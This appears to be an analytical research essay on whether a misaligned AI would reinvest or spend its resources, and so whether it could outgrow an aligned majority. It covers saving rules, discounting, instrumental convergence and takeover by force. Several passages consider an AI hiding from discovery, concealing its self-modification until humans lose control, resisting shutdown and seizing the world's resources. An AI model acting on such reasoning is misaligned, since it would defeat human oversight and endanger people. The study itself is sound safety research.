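Spending that isn't proportional to income can't offset the tax permanently. Suppose both sides reinvest everything, except that the AI starts by spending half its property on a monument. That sets it back by one doubling. A 10% tax sets the aligned side back by a tenth of a doubling each time the AI doubles, so the AI catches up after ten doublings. If it had spent nine tenths of its property, it would catch up after 33. Spending a fixed amount each year, for example on upkeep, has nearly the same effect. Both kinds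 of spending give the aligned side only a temporary advantage, while spending a constant share of income can offset the tax for as long as growth lasts. If the AI stops growing altogether, that more than offsets the tax.

### Where a saving rate comes from

The saving rates above are arbitrary. In 1928 the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey worked out how much a far-sighted planner should save, given its values. The rule that now carries his name is

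g = (r − d)/h

where g is the growth rate of consumption, d is the discount rate and h measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If consumption rises by 1%, an additional paperclip is worth about h% less. With h at 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an additional clip (this is the logarithmic case). With h at 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter.

The rule comes from weighing paperclips now against more paperclips later. If the AI makes one fewer paperclip this year and invests the steel, it can make 1 + r extra next year. But it values each of those less, by d because they come later and by hg because it will already have more paperclips. If r is larger than d + hg, the AI should invest more, and if r is smaller, it should spend more. Under the best plan, r equals d + hg, and rearranging gives the rule.

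When the return is constant, resources and consumption grow at the same rate, so the saving rate is g/r, or (1 − d/r)/h. A perfectly patient AI has a d of zero, so it saves 1/h of its income. If h is 2, it saves half. *A Partial Hamiltonian Approach for Current Value Hamiltonian Systems* (2013) solves a standard growth model with constant returns, and its formula gives the same answer, since yearly consumption is half the net return on capital.

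Patience alone doesn't make an AI a pure accumulator. An AI that values next century's paperclips as much as today's may still spend some of its return now, because it expects to be far richer next century, when an additional clip will hardly matter to it. At a return of 10%, this AI's consumption grows by 5% a year, so the value it places on an additional clip falls by 10% a year, which exactly cancels the return. By the time a pure accumulator has doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its original size, this AI has grown to 32 times its original size.

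The next table shows the saving rates that follow from different values of d, r and h.

| | h = 1 | h = 1.5 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Discount rate 3%, return 10% | 70% | 47% | 35% |
| Discount rate 3%, return 30% | 90% | 60% | 45% |

The rule breaks down for some very patient agents. If h is 1 or below and the AI doesn't discount the future, it always prefers to start spending later, so it never starts. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, state that ruling this out in their model requires a discount rate larger than (1 − h) times the growth rate. In practice, an AI that doesn't meet this condition only accumulates resources.

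Mild impatience would do little to slow an AI in a fast-growing economy, because the saving rate gets closer to 1/h as returns rise. Growiec and Prettner expect an economy run entirely by AI to grow by perhaps 20% to 30% a year, in line with the past growth of computing power, and returns would have to be at least that high. At a return of 30%, a discount rate of 3% reduces an AI's saving by only a tenth, as the table shows. With h at 1, an AI would need a discount rate of 15% to spend half its income at that return.

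The value of h for a misaligned AI is unknown. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2, which cover most estimates for people. They also model a misaligned AI that maximises the discounted value of a good of its own, such as paperclips, with the same discount rate and h as a human planner. This keeps the mathematics simple, but there is no particular reason to expect a real system to match a human planner in these respects. The logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices correspond to an h of 1, but those choices were about quantities of goods in hypothetical questions, so they give little evidence of how an AI would spread its own consumption over time.

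The aligned side grows at (r(1 − t) − d)/h. If both sides have the same h, the AI grows faster unless its discount rate is at least r × t higher than the aligned side's. With a 10% tax, that difference is one percentage point at a 10% return and three points at a 30% return.

An AI driven by habits and urges doesn't plan in this way, but its habits can still produce a saving rate. In the model of Asano and colleagues, households don't plan. Each one occasionally copies the saving rate of whichever neighbour consumes the most. If they copy often, saving falls close to zero and the economy stays poor, because over short periods the biggest spenders look the most successful. Average saving comes within 1% of the best possible rate when households copy rarely, because savers then have time to become rich enough to consume more than anyone else. In that case, households split into rich ones that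 save about 90% and poor ones that save about 5%.

Training also selects habits by their results, so something similar might happen to an AI. Short tasks would favour habits that bring immediate rewards, and long tasks might teach it to save. But the comparison is loose, because developers train AI systems on many goals besides consumption.

### One patient goal among many

A misaligned AI may have many goals, most of which favor spending soon. If even one goal is patient and can always use more resources, the AI may end up saving almost as much as one that reinvests everything.

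Suppose the AI spends all the income from half its property on various urges and reinvests all the income from the other half for a patient goal. At first it saves 50% of its income. Once the reinvested half has doubled, it is twice as large as the other half, and the AI saves two thirds of its income. After five doublings, it saves 97%. After ten, it owns about 512 times its original property, about half of what it would own if it had reinvested all its income from the start. If it had saved 50% of its income throughout, it would own 32 times its original property.

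So the urges cost the AI a share of its property once, and growth then approaches full speed. If the patient goal starts with only a tenth, the AI ends up about ten times smaller than a pure accumulator, which is a delay of 3.3 doublings. With a hundredth, the delay is 6.6 doublings. (The same process among separate owners leads to the argument that the most patient one eventually owns nearly everything.)

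The result depends on the patient goal keeping its share. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) gives a formula for the discount rate of a group whose members differ in patience, and it applies equally well to goals within one AI. In the logarithmic case, the group's value for next year is a weighted average of its members' values. If two goals have equal weight, and one values next year as much as this year while the other values it 80% as much, the average is 90%, a discount rate of about 11%.

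If the AI makes one plan at the start and sticks to it, the impatient goal's weight shrinks by a fifth every year, because that goal discounts each later year by a fifth. After 20 years the AI's discount rate is about 0.2%. But if the AI reconsiders each year and gives both goals equal weight again, its discount rate stays at 11%. At a return of 10%, it would slowly run down its capital despite its patient goal. An AI with urges that return at full strength every day may behave more like this second case, unless it can set aside some property for its patient goal that it can't later spend on those urges.

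### How many doublings are there?

All of these effects grow with the number of doublings, and energy use gives a rough idea of how many are available. People now use about 20 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 19 trillion times as much, which is about 44 doublings.

The first 13 doublings would bring energy use up to all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The other 31 need collectors in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, as Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The count could be too low, since technology may get more out of each watt, or too high, if materials or waste heat stop growth earlier. Once all the Sun's energy is in use, further growth depends on travel to other stars. Even if an owner expands in every direction at a fixed speed, the volume it reaches grows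 only with the cube of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

If the number of doublings is about 44, small differences in growth rate become large differences in resources. Suppose both sides reinvest everything, but a tax lowers the aligned side's growth rate by 10%. Over 44 doublings, the aligned side's resources would shrink by a factor of 21 relative to the misaligned side's. A 99% share would fall to 82%, and a 50% share to less than 5%.

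Lower saving on both sides would not make the outcome closer if growth stops when all the Sun's output is in use, rather than at a fixed date, because both sides would just take longer to reach that limit. In the earlier example, the aligned side grows at 0.72 of the full rate and the misaligned side at 0.5. The aligned side needs about 61 full-rate doubling times to double 44 times, and its lead grows by a factor of about 11,000 over that period. Halving both sides' saving rates would double the time and leave the final split unchanged.

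The contest could also end earlier. Forethought considers whether countries would claim space resources in proportion to their economies, or whether whoever gets there first could take nearly all of them. In either case, a temporary lead could become permanent. If the two sides in the reverse case above divided the solar system after ten doublings, the aligned side would keep its 81% instead of falling further. Any spending by the AI before such a division would permanently reduce its share, while later spending would set it back much less.

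Estimates of how long ten doublings would take vary a lot. Growth of 20% to 30% a year means a doubling every two to three and a half years, so ten would take about 23 to 35 years. Forethought guesses that soon after AI can do all human work, physical capital would double in about a year, and it considers doublings in weeks plausible at the limits of technology. At one doubling a year, ten would take a decade, which would not give an aligned majority much time to notice that it is saving too little.

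### When larger owners grow faster

So far we have assumed that a large owner earns the same return as a small one, but Forethought gives a reason to doubt this. Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect this. If it happens, and countries don't trade or copy each other, the country that starts out largest grows fastest and eventually produces over 99% of the world's output.

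The essay illustrates this with a curve on which the growth rate is proportional to size. Adding a saving rate s gives dK/dt = s × k × K², where K is size and k is a constant. The side with the larger product of saving rate and starting size then pulls ahead. In the reverse case above, the aligned side starts with 99 units and grows as if it saved 45%, a product of about 45. The AI starts with one unit and saves 90%, a product of 0.9. With returns that rise this steeply, the AI's share shrinks towards nothing and it never overtakes the aligned side, as it did within 15 doublings when returns were equal.

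If the AI starts with 40 units and the aligned side with 60, the products are 36 and 27, and the AI pulls ahead despite its smaller size. With increasing returns, spending matters most when the sides are close in size. A large enough majority can spend heavily and still stay ahead, but how large it must be depends on how steeply returns rise. If the growth rate rises only with the square root of size, an AI with one unit against 99 could win by saving about ten times as much as the aligned side does after tax.

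Trade weakens this advantage. Growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, so an AI that buys and sells freely in the world economy can grow as fast as everyone else, and the outcome again depends on saving rates. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by cutting off trade, since the others could still trade among themselves. It would also have to do without imports such as chip-making machines in the short term. An aligned majority could cut off a misaligned AI in the same way, but it would first have to know which AI to exclude.

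Countries that are behind can also copy technology without the cost of inventing it, which Forethought considers the strongest objection to its own argument. The leader would need a large, coordinated effort to keep its discoveries secret. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrecy to become much easier once AIs do the research, because no human would know the secrets and it wouldn't be hard to stop the AIs from leaking them. Even a small nation with a head start of years could then outgrow the world, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This assumes that the AIs keep their owners' secrets, but a misaligned AI on the research team might leak them, or might already have everything it needs to copy the technology.

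When a small owner has only a short lead, spending even a little could decide the outcome. Forethought imagines an AI company that has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If its capital doubles every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion. A misaligned AI in the company's position would have to save at least 96% of its income to pass $400 trillion in time. If it spent half, it would reach only about $23 trillion. Forethought would bet against capital doubling this fast right after AI matches human workers, though it says in a later note that this is more plausible after a burst of progress in AI software.

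### Taking resources by force

The growth equation has no term for theft. An AI that owns 1% of the world's resources and seizes the rest multiplies its property by 100. Growing that much without theft would take 6.6 doublings if it saved everything, and twice as long if it saved half. If it can seize the rest early, its saving rate up to then hardly matters. Forethought deliberately excludes military force from its analysis, so its thresholds hold only while neither side can take what the other owns.

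Spending would still slow an AI that needs to reach a certain size before it can attack. Saving only half its income would double the time this takes, and the required size may rise in the meantime if its opponent is growing too. But once an AI has control, its spending doesn't protect humans. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an AI that takes over and doesn't care about humans uses all energy and materials for its own ends, and people die at once because nothing is left to keep them alive. A higher discount rate would make that AI produce more paperclips early on and grow more slowly afterwards, but people would still die.

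## Would a capable AI put off its spending until it had grown?

Even an AI that cares only about spending has a reason to save first, because saved resources can grow. Suppose its steel plant can double every year. If it reinvests a tonne of steel instead of making it into paperclips today, it could make two tonnes of paperclips next year or about a thousand tonnes in ten years. An AI capable enough to compete with humanity would presumably notice this. It might then behave like a pure accumulator for as long as growth lasts, whatever it eventually wanted to do with its resources.

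### Resources as a means to almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, including a tendency to acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It needs computers to run its algorithms, and money for chess books and tutors would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because the sooner it gets resources, the longer it can use them and the sooner it can stop others from using them.

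The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some things, such as survival, better technology and more resources, would help an agent reach almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. They don't need human greed to do so. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot keeps out of traffic even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee if a truck smashes it.

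Instrumental convergence explains why an AI would want more resources, but the AI must also be willing to wait for them. Formal models can easily assume this patience. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions and lets an agent use resources from one region to act in others. The agent will drain a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use the resources to gain something elsewhere. It values only the state of the universe at the final step. Paperclips made on the first day count only if they still exist at the end, so this agent could never be impatient.

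Bostrom notes that an agent might not invest if, with the technology it has, expansion would take too many resources to be worthwhile. An agent that starts late may find that others have claimed everything, and a very high discount rate would also discourage investment. He treats these cases as qualifications, but a misaligned AI's discount rate could determine whether it spends its resources or reinvests them.

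### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman gave a detailed argument for growing first and spending later. He imagined two civilisations, near each other in an otherwise empty universe, that start settling it at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible and never divert anything from it. Shulman argued that the two would still be almost evenly matched, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start creating happy lives.

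The Eudaimonians do have to carry their values with them. Shulman assumed that both sides would use self-replicating probes, which land in a new star system and build more probes from the material there. Each probe needs an AI, maps of the sky and a library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives later might increase that data by one part in a billion. Because data is only a small part of a probe's mass, they might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than random differences in the distances between stars.

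This handicap of a trillionth would make no real difference, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and probes can only ever get to those within some billions of light years. In an infinite universe without that limit, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take almost everything beyond them. Shulman also expected the instructions to survive billions of years of copying, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors far better than living cells can.

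A harder problem is what the economist Robin Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. Locust machines that had fallen behind the frontier might take a whole solar system apart to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up. The Eudaimonians would do some of this too early on, when a little extra speed lets them claim many more galaxies. As the reachable universe fills up, they gain less and less from extra speed. When they settle the last systems, they have nowhere further to expand, so they can use those systems for happy lives.

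Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation that competed as hard as the rest and used each system only once that system had fallen too far behind the frontier to help. But he said this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe isn't the same problem as finding a human with that much patience.

Shulman's argument works just as well with paperclips in place of happy lives. A paperclip AI could put one instruction in every probe and make no clips until it had settled everything it could reach. It would be a pure accumulator for billions of years, and its goal of making paperclips would slow it by only about one part in a trillion.

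The reply to Hanson is less convincing for a misaligned AI, though. The Eudaimonians already want to wait, and they design their probes to wait too. But nobody designs a misaligned AI's patience, and if training has left it impatient, it wouldn't want to build patient probes even though it could.

### The waiting condition

An AI that values each additional paperclip as much as the one before (linear utility) puts off spending whenever the return on its investments is higher than its discount rate. If the return is r and the discount rate is d, each year of waiting multiplies the value of its resources by (1 + r)/(1 + d).

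The table shows how many tonnes of paperclips today the AI would value as much as investing one tonne of steel for ten years and then making paperclips. When the number is above 1, the AI prefers to wait.

| Discount rate | Return 10% | Return 30% | Return 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 8.5 | 629 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 165 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 18 |

A very impatient AI, with an annual discount rate of 50%, values a paperclip in ten years at less than 2% of a paperclip today. But if its resources double every year, it still does 18 times better by waiting ten years to spend them. The faster AI makes the economy grow, the more impatient an AI with linear values has to be before it will spend anything.

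Space is different because the delays are so long. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate while its expansion, limited by the speed of light, keeps slowing in percentage terms. He argues that the agent would still keep expanding, because discounting shrinks the present value of the resources spent on a future probe as well as the value of what the probe will gain.

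This works if the gains come soon after the launch. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes about 42 years to reach the nearest star. An AI with a discount rate of 50% a year values a tonne of clips made there on arrival at about 40 billionths of a tonne made here today. But a planet with the Earth's mass, 6 × 10^21 tonnes, would still be worth some 240 trillion tonnes of clips today, which easily justifies a thousand-tonne probe.

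The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. At a discount rate of only 0.01% a year, waiting 2.5 million years divides the value of anything there by more than 10^108. The galaxy's mass is around 10^39 tonnes, so the AI wouldn't give up a single paperclip for it. Shulman's plan therefore makes sense only for an AI with almost perfect patience, though an AI with very little patience could still have reason to grow first on Earth and in the solar system.

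### When a higher return leads to more spending

So far we have assumed that every paperclip is worth the same to the AI. If extra clips quickly lose value, a higher return can make it spend more now.

Suppose an AI has 100 tonnes of steel and can make clips only this year and next. It values both years equally, but doubling the number of clips it makes in a year cuts the value of an additional clip that year to a quarter. If saved steel doesn't grow, the AI uses 50 tonnes each year. If saved steel quadruples by next year, the AI uses 67 tonnes this year and turns the other 33 into 133. If saved steel grows a hundredfold, it uses 91 tonnes this year, and the remaining 9 or so become about 909. A higher return makes each saved tonne more productive, but it also gives the AI so much steel next year that it has little use for more.

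The Ramsey rule gives the same pattern over many years. With a discount rate of 3% and these quickly diminishing returns to spending, an AI consumes 6.5% of its wealth a year when the return on investment is 10%, and 16.5% when it is 30%. Its income rises faster than its consumption, so it saves a larger share of its income at the higher return.

This exception depends on the AI judging each year's consumption separately. If it cares about the total number of paperclips it ever makes, it has no reason to spread production over the years. It can wait until growth ends and make them all then, even if the billionth clip is worth much less to it than the first.

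### When the AI might lose everything

The risk of being shut down or having its resources seized affects an AI's choice in the same way as impatience. Suppose an AI doesn't discount the future at all and its plant doubles every year, but each year humans have a 60% chance of discovering it and taking everything. For every tonne it invests, it can expect 0.8 tonnes next year (40% of 2 tonnes), so it should spend now. An AI that discounts the future at 50% a year would switch from waiting to spending once the yearly risk passed 25%.

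The effect is much weaker if the risk is temporary. If the 60% risk lasts for three years and then disappears, the first AI can expect about half a tonne for each tonne invested after three years and just over a tonne after four, with the amount doubling every year after that. It should wait and hope to survive. A patient AI might spend if the danger is permanent, or if it faces a definite end, such as replacement by a newer model, and can't pass anything on.

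For the risk of shutdown to favour early spending, the AI must also gain something from spending that shutdown won't undo. If it wants paperclips that last, and humans would melt them down after shutting it down, making them early achieves nothing. An AI that can reduce the risk by hiding or building defences may put its resources into that instead.

One commenter on Shulman's argument raised a similar problem, doubting that settlers could defend captured star systems without investing everything in attack and defence. The reply was that such threats might spoil very long-term plans, such as using energy slowly over trillions of years while the universe cools and computing gets more efficient, but that the settlers could still use up their resources quickly on computation.

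### Insurance for easily satisfied AIs

An AI with satiable values may still want unlimited resources to keep its paperclips safe, and Bostrom argues that even more modest goals could lead to the same behaviour. An AI that wants only 32 paperclips could recount them and repeatedly test whether they meet the specifications. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but if nothing else would do more for its goal, the AI will keep testing and gathering resources for more tests.

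*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of chapter 8 of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the same problem in an AI that wants ten paperclips. It is an example of infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom extends the point to an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet. Such an AI could still use the rest of the universe for computers that plan the best use of the planet, and for defences around it. Once it can build one self-replicating probe, further expansion takes very few of its resources, so even a tiny benefit would justify it.

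If Bostrom is right, satiable values would not slow an AI's growth. An AI that wanted only 32 paperclips would make them right away and put the rest of its resources into growth and security. Some security spending doesn't contribute to growth, since steel in a vault wall can't produce more steel. But unless it is in immediate danger, an AI with a long future to protect would do better to invest in growth first and build most of its defenses later.

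Bostrom's argument holds only if gathering more resources has no relevant downside for the AI. Suppose the AI is already 99.9999% sure it has made its paperclips. Further checks can add at most one in a million to its chance of success. If seizing more land carries a one in a thousand risk that humans will fight back and destroy the clips, the AI stands to lose about a thousand times what it could gain. A weak AI with satiable values might therefore leave other people's land alone. It could still grow through ordinary trade, which provokes fewer people, and once it was too strong for anyone to resist, it would no longer risk losing the clips to humans.

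Deadlines also affect whether and when an AI has reason to gather resources. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. But it might gather them afterwards, to make sure that it had delivered the milk. If its goal is instead to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing it does after ten minutes can help, so it has no reason to gather resources then.

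### One open-ended preference

A misaligned AI will probably have many preferences. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, another page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single preference that is hard to satisfy would make the AI want more resources, even if most of the others were easy to satisfy. People want only so much oxygen, but someone who also wants to make the world better can always use more resources. In the same way, an AI might satisfy nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the last one. That goal could be something it never has enough of, something it is never certain it has achieved, or something it wants to defend forever, perhaps against aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

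Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier the AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is open-ended. Suppose each preference has a 5% chance of being open-ended. With 20 independent preferences, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. But the preferences probably wouldn't be independent, since they all come from the same training. An AI trained only on short tasks might have a hundred preferences that all concern the next hour.

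The argument gives a good reason to expect a misaligned AI to want more than it has. But an AI with an open-ended preference may still be impatient, and so spend its resources. It will save only if it is also patient and its share of the property is secure.

A single preference can also restrain an AI. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. If one insatiable desire among a hundred preferences is enough to make an AI seek the universe's resources, one strong scruple might be enough to stop it from taking them. Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to think the AI is more likely to act on the desire, since it can often do so without violating the scruple, for example by settling empty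 planets.

### AIs that mean to wait

Some AIs would fail to wait even when waiting would be better by their own standards. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out that economists usually assume exponential discounting, under which an agent sticks to its plans. Almost every other way of discounting makes an agent time-inconsistent, so its preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential formula in 1937, stressed that it was arbitrary, and the usual definition of rationality doesn't require it. Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that an AI will almost certainly be time-inconsistent if its way of discounting simply emerges from training.

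In the simplest hyperbolic formula, a reward t periods away is worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Suppose an AI discounts paperclips this way, with t in years, and its plant grows by 50% a year for ten years and then stops growing. At the start, the AI would like to wait all ten years. Its plant would then be 58 times its original size, which is worth 5.2 times as much to it as spending everything now. But waiting just one year is worth only 0.75 times as much as spending now.

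What happens next depends on whether the AI foresees that its preferences will change. Miller and Yampolskiy call an agent naive if it doesn't. A naive AI starts saving and expects to continue for the full ten years. After six years, it still narrowly prefers to wait the remaining four. After seven, waiting the remaining three is worth only 0.84 times as much as spending now, so it spends everything. It has 17 times its starting resources by then, instead of the 58 times it had planned on.

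A sophisticated agent knows that its preferences will change, and in this case it does far worse. It can predict that with one year to go it will spend instead of waiting. With two years to go, it therefore knows that waiting would delay its spending by only one year, and it spends then too. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so it spends everything on the first day. It does this even though it understands growth, because it can't trust itself to keep waiting.

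Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a related failure in which an AI has both short-term and long-term preferences, but the short-term ones drive its decisions and lead to results that are bad by the standards of the long-term ones. Humans do this all the time, and Byrnes thinks an AI could too. For example, an AI with an urge to speed up every slow program it finds might keep spending its computing power on that, even though it sincerely prefers to save it for the next century.

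### Would such an AI reform itself?

People with these problems set up automatic pension payments or ask friends to hold them to a promise. An AI might instead be able to change its own preferences. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals, express them as utility functions and behave more and more like the rational agents of economics.

The hyperbolic AI in the example discounts every reward by its distance from the present. Miller and Yampolskiy show that it could rewrite its preferences to always measure that distance from the date of the rewrite instead. Its future choices would then match the plan it has today. Seven years after the rewrite, it would discount the following year by only 12.5%, well below its return of 50%, so it would wait the full ten years. Its discount rate would keep falling for as long as it existed, so an AI that at first wanted to spend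 almost at once would become very patient.

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might not change its preferences this way, at least at first. Three of them would only delay or complicate the change. The AI might hide its ability to modify itself until humans no longer control it, it might be too busy seizing resources to spare a few nanoseconds, or it might have trouble measuring elapsed time near black holes or close to the speed of light. The fourth is that the AI might save without changing its preferences, by binding its future self in some other way, such as limiting that self's intelligence or resources. The last two are that the AI might be unable to modify itself, perhaps because its developers prevented it, or might not want to.

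An AI with strong urges might well not want to put off its spending. In Byrnes's account, an agent considers one thought after another and acts on those that appeal to it at that moment, so a plan to remove an urge would have to appeal to an AI that still has the urge. But the AI might need only a short time when its urges are inactive. If it spent an hour in a place with no slow programs to trigger them, it could act on its long-term preferences and lock up most of its computers so that it couldn't spend them on its urges later. Such an AI would go on spending only if its urges were almost always active, or if it had no way to lock anything up.

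Yudkowsky and Soares expect that laziness would not hold a capable AI back, even if it put no effort into improving itself. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they write that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium" (a satisficing AI stops once the result is good enough), because a lazy AI that can easily build a harder-working one to do its job has no reason not to. Their main reason, given in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, is that a mind that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes only a little and also avoids building anything that would push harder. They call this a recurring lesson of the research so far but cite no experiment for it. A lazy AI would also have its own alignment problem, since it would have to make sure that the AI it built wanted the right things, which could take a lot of work.

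According to a popular argument, capable AIs will become consistent because they won't let others exploit their inconsistencies. For example, suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically by the day and is due to receive $16 on Tuesday. On Monday, it will pay 50 cents to swap this for $30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, it will pay another 50 cents to swap back. It ends up with $15 instead of $16, and the other dollar goes to whoever traded with it.

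In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales doubts that this pressure is strong enough to make AIs fully consistent. An exploitable agent loses nothing until someone who knows its preferences exploits them, and people who want to take advantage of an AI can lie to it or threaten it instead. Consistency also takes computing power and training that could go into other abilities. Bales gives the example of company boards, which decide by majority vote even though this can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies have kept the practice despite fierce competition. He concludes that AIs will probably become more consistent mainly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk.

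However, an AI that fails to save loses out even if nobody exploits it. The naive AI that spends in its seventh year ends up with 17 instead of 58. It would also face the decision to spend or save constantly, so by Bales's own standard, inconsistency is likely to disappear here. Developers who train AIs to run businesses for years at a time would also be selecting against this inconsistency.

But even a perfectly consistent AI can be impatient. An AI that discounts the future by 80% every year, at a constant rate, never regrets its choices or goes back on a plan, so nobody can exploit it in the way just described. It also has no reason to change its discount rate, because that would lead it to do things it doesn't now want, and Bostrom argues that agents generally try to keep their final goals. Greater intelligence wouldn't make it more patient either. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's example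 of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

### How far the case for power extends to waiting

An AI that grows first gains power, and power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that writers often move too quickly from claiming that something would be useful to an agent to claiming that the agent will pursue it. He is criticizing the prediction that AIs will disempower humanity, but the same objection applies to the prediction that an AI will save. Saving would help an AI get more of what it wants later, but whether it saves depends on what else it wants, including what it wants today.

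In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) models an agent as having more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of results, counting gambles as well as certain outcomes. If one position offers everything the other does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked this way.

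For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because the second leaves a one in twelve chance of that outcome. An agent that cares about getting only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Nobody can say which position an agent would choose without knowing its goals.

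Saving and spending are hard to rank for a similar reason. An AI that builds furnaces this year can make far more paperclips later, but it gives up the paperclips it could have made this year. If it cares about when it gets its paperclips, neither choice offers everything the other does.

Tarsney thinks arguments from power predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. They may predict little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent wants. The chance of taking over could make even a very impatient AI wait, but only if the takeover would come soon enough. Suppose an AI with linear values owns 1% of the world's resources, discounts at 50% a year and is sure that it can eventually take the rest. If the takeover is ten years away, owning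 everything then is worth as much to the AI as having about 1.7% of the world's resources today. That is more than the 1% it could spend now, so it waits. If the takeover is twelve years away, the equivalent is less than 0.8%, so the AI spends what it has.

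## Would the aligned side save more?

If a misaligned AI spends half its income, people's wealth grows faster than the AI's only if they and their AIs save more than half of their income. Alignment doesn't guarantee this, because an aligned AI will sell furnaces to buy houses for its human owners if that's what they want.

The world saved 26.1% of its output in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), and households and governments consumed the other 74% or so. The saving rate was 38.9% in emerging and developing Asia, 22.1% in advanced economies and 16.8% in the United States. These figures include money spent replacing worn-out buildings and machines. If replacements take 15% of output, the world saves only about 13% of what remains.

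Even if people saved 26% of their income, a misaligned AI could spend three quarters of its own and still keep up with them, given a 10% alignment tax. Few far-sighted AIs would spend that much. An AI with logarithmic values and a 30% return would need a discount rate of about 23% a year to do so.

### What an aligned AI has to pay for

The post *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists what people want besides flexible long-run influence: to stay alive, to keep in touch with the rest of the world without going insane, and to satisfy many other preferences. In a growing economy, some of these soon cost almost nothing, while others could take up the same share of income forever.

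Food, shelter and medicine are mostly of the first kind. Suppose people were content with what the world consumes today, about 74% of current output. That would be 37% of output after one doubling and 0.07% after ten. Even five times today's consumption would be less than 0.4% after ten doublings. Population growth hardly changes this, because a population growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, while an economy growing at 25% a year doubles more than 20 times in that period. As with any fixed upkeep, the lasting effect is a delay, here of about two doublings.

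The cost of protection is harder to estimate because it depends on what the misaligned AI does. Suppose the AI owns 1% of the world's resources and spends a tenth of its income on attacks, such as engineered plagues. If defence costs ten times as much as attack, people have to spend about 1% of their income on it, or about 10% if it costs a hundred times as much. The share rises if the AI grows faster than they do. Spending on attacks also slows the AI's growth by a tenth.

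Christiano considered some kinds of protection that would use fewer resources. People could go into cold storage until it was safe to revive them, which he thought workable but very unpopular. To avoid manipulation, they could stop talking to each other except in tightly controlled settings, but they may not be willing to live that way. He also pointed out that AIs could be the ones at a disadvantage, since they depend on complex infrastructure that people could attack.

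People use few extra resources while they decide what they want, since they would have to eat anyway. Their uncertainty is even a reason to save, because more resources will probably let them do more of whatever they decide on. The main drawback of deliberating is that it slows them down. If an aligned AI has to ask before it does anything irreversible, such as dismantling a planet, it may lose ground to one that doesn't ask.

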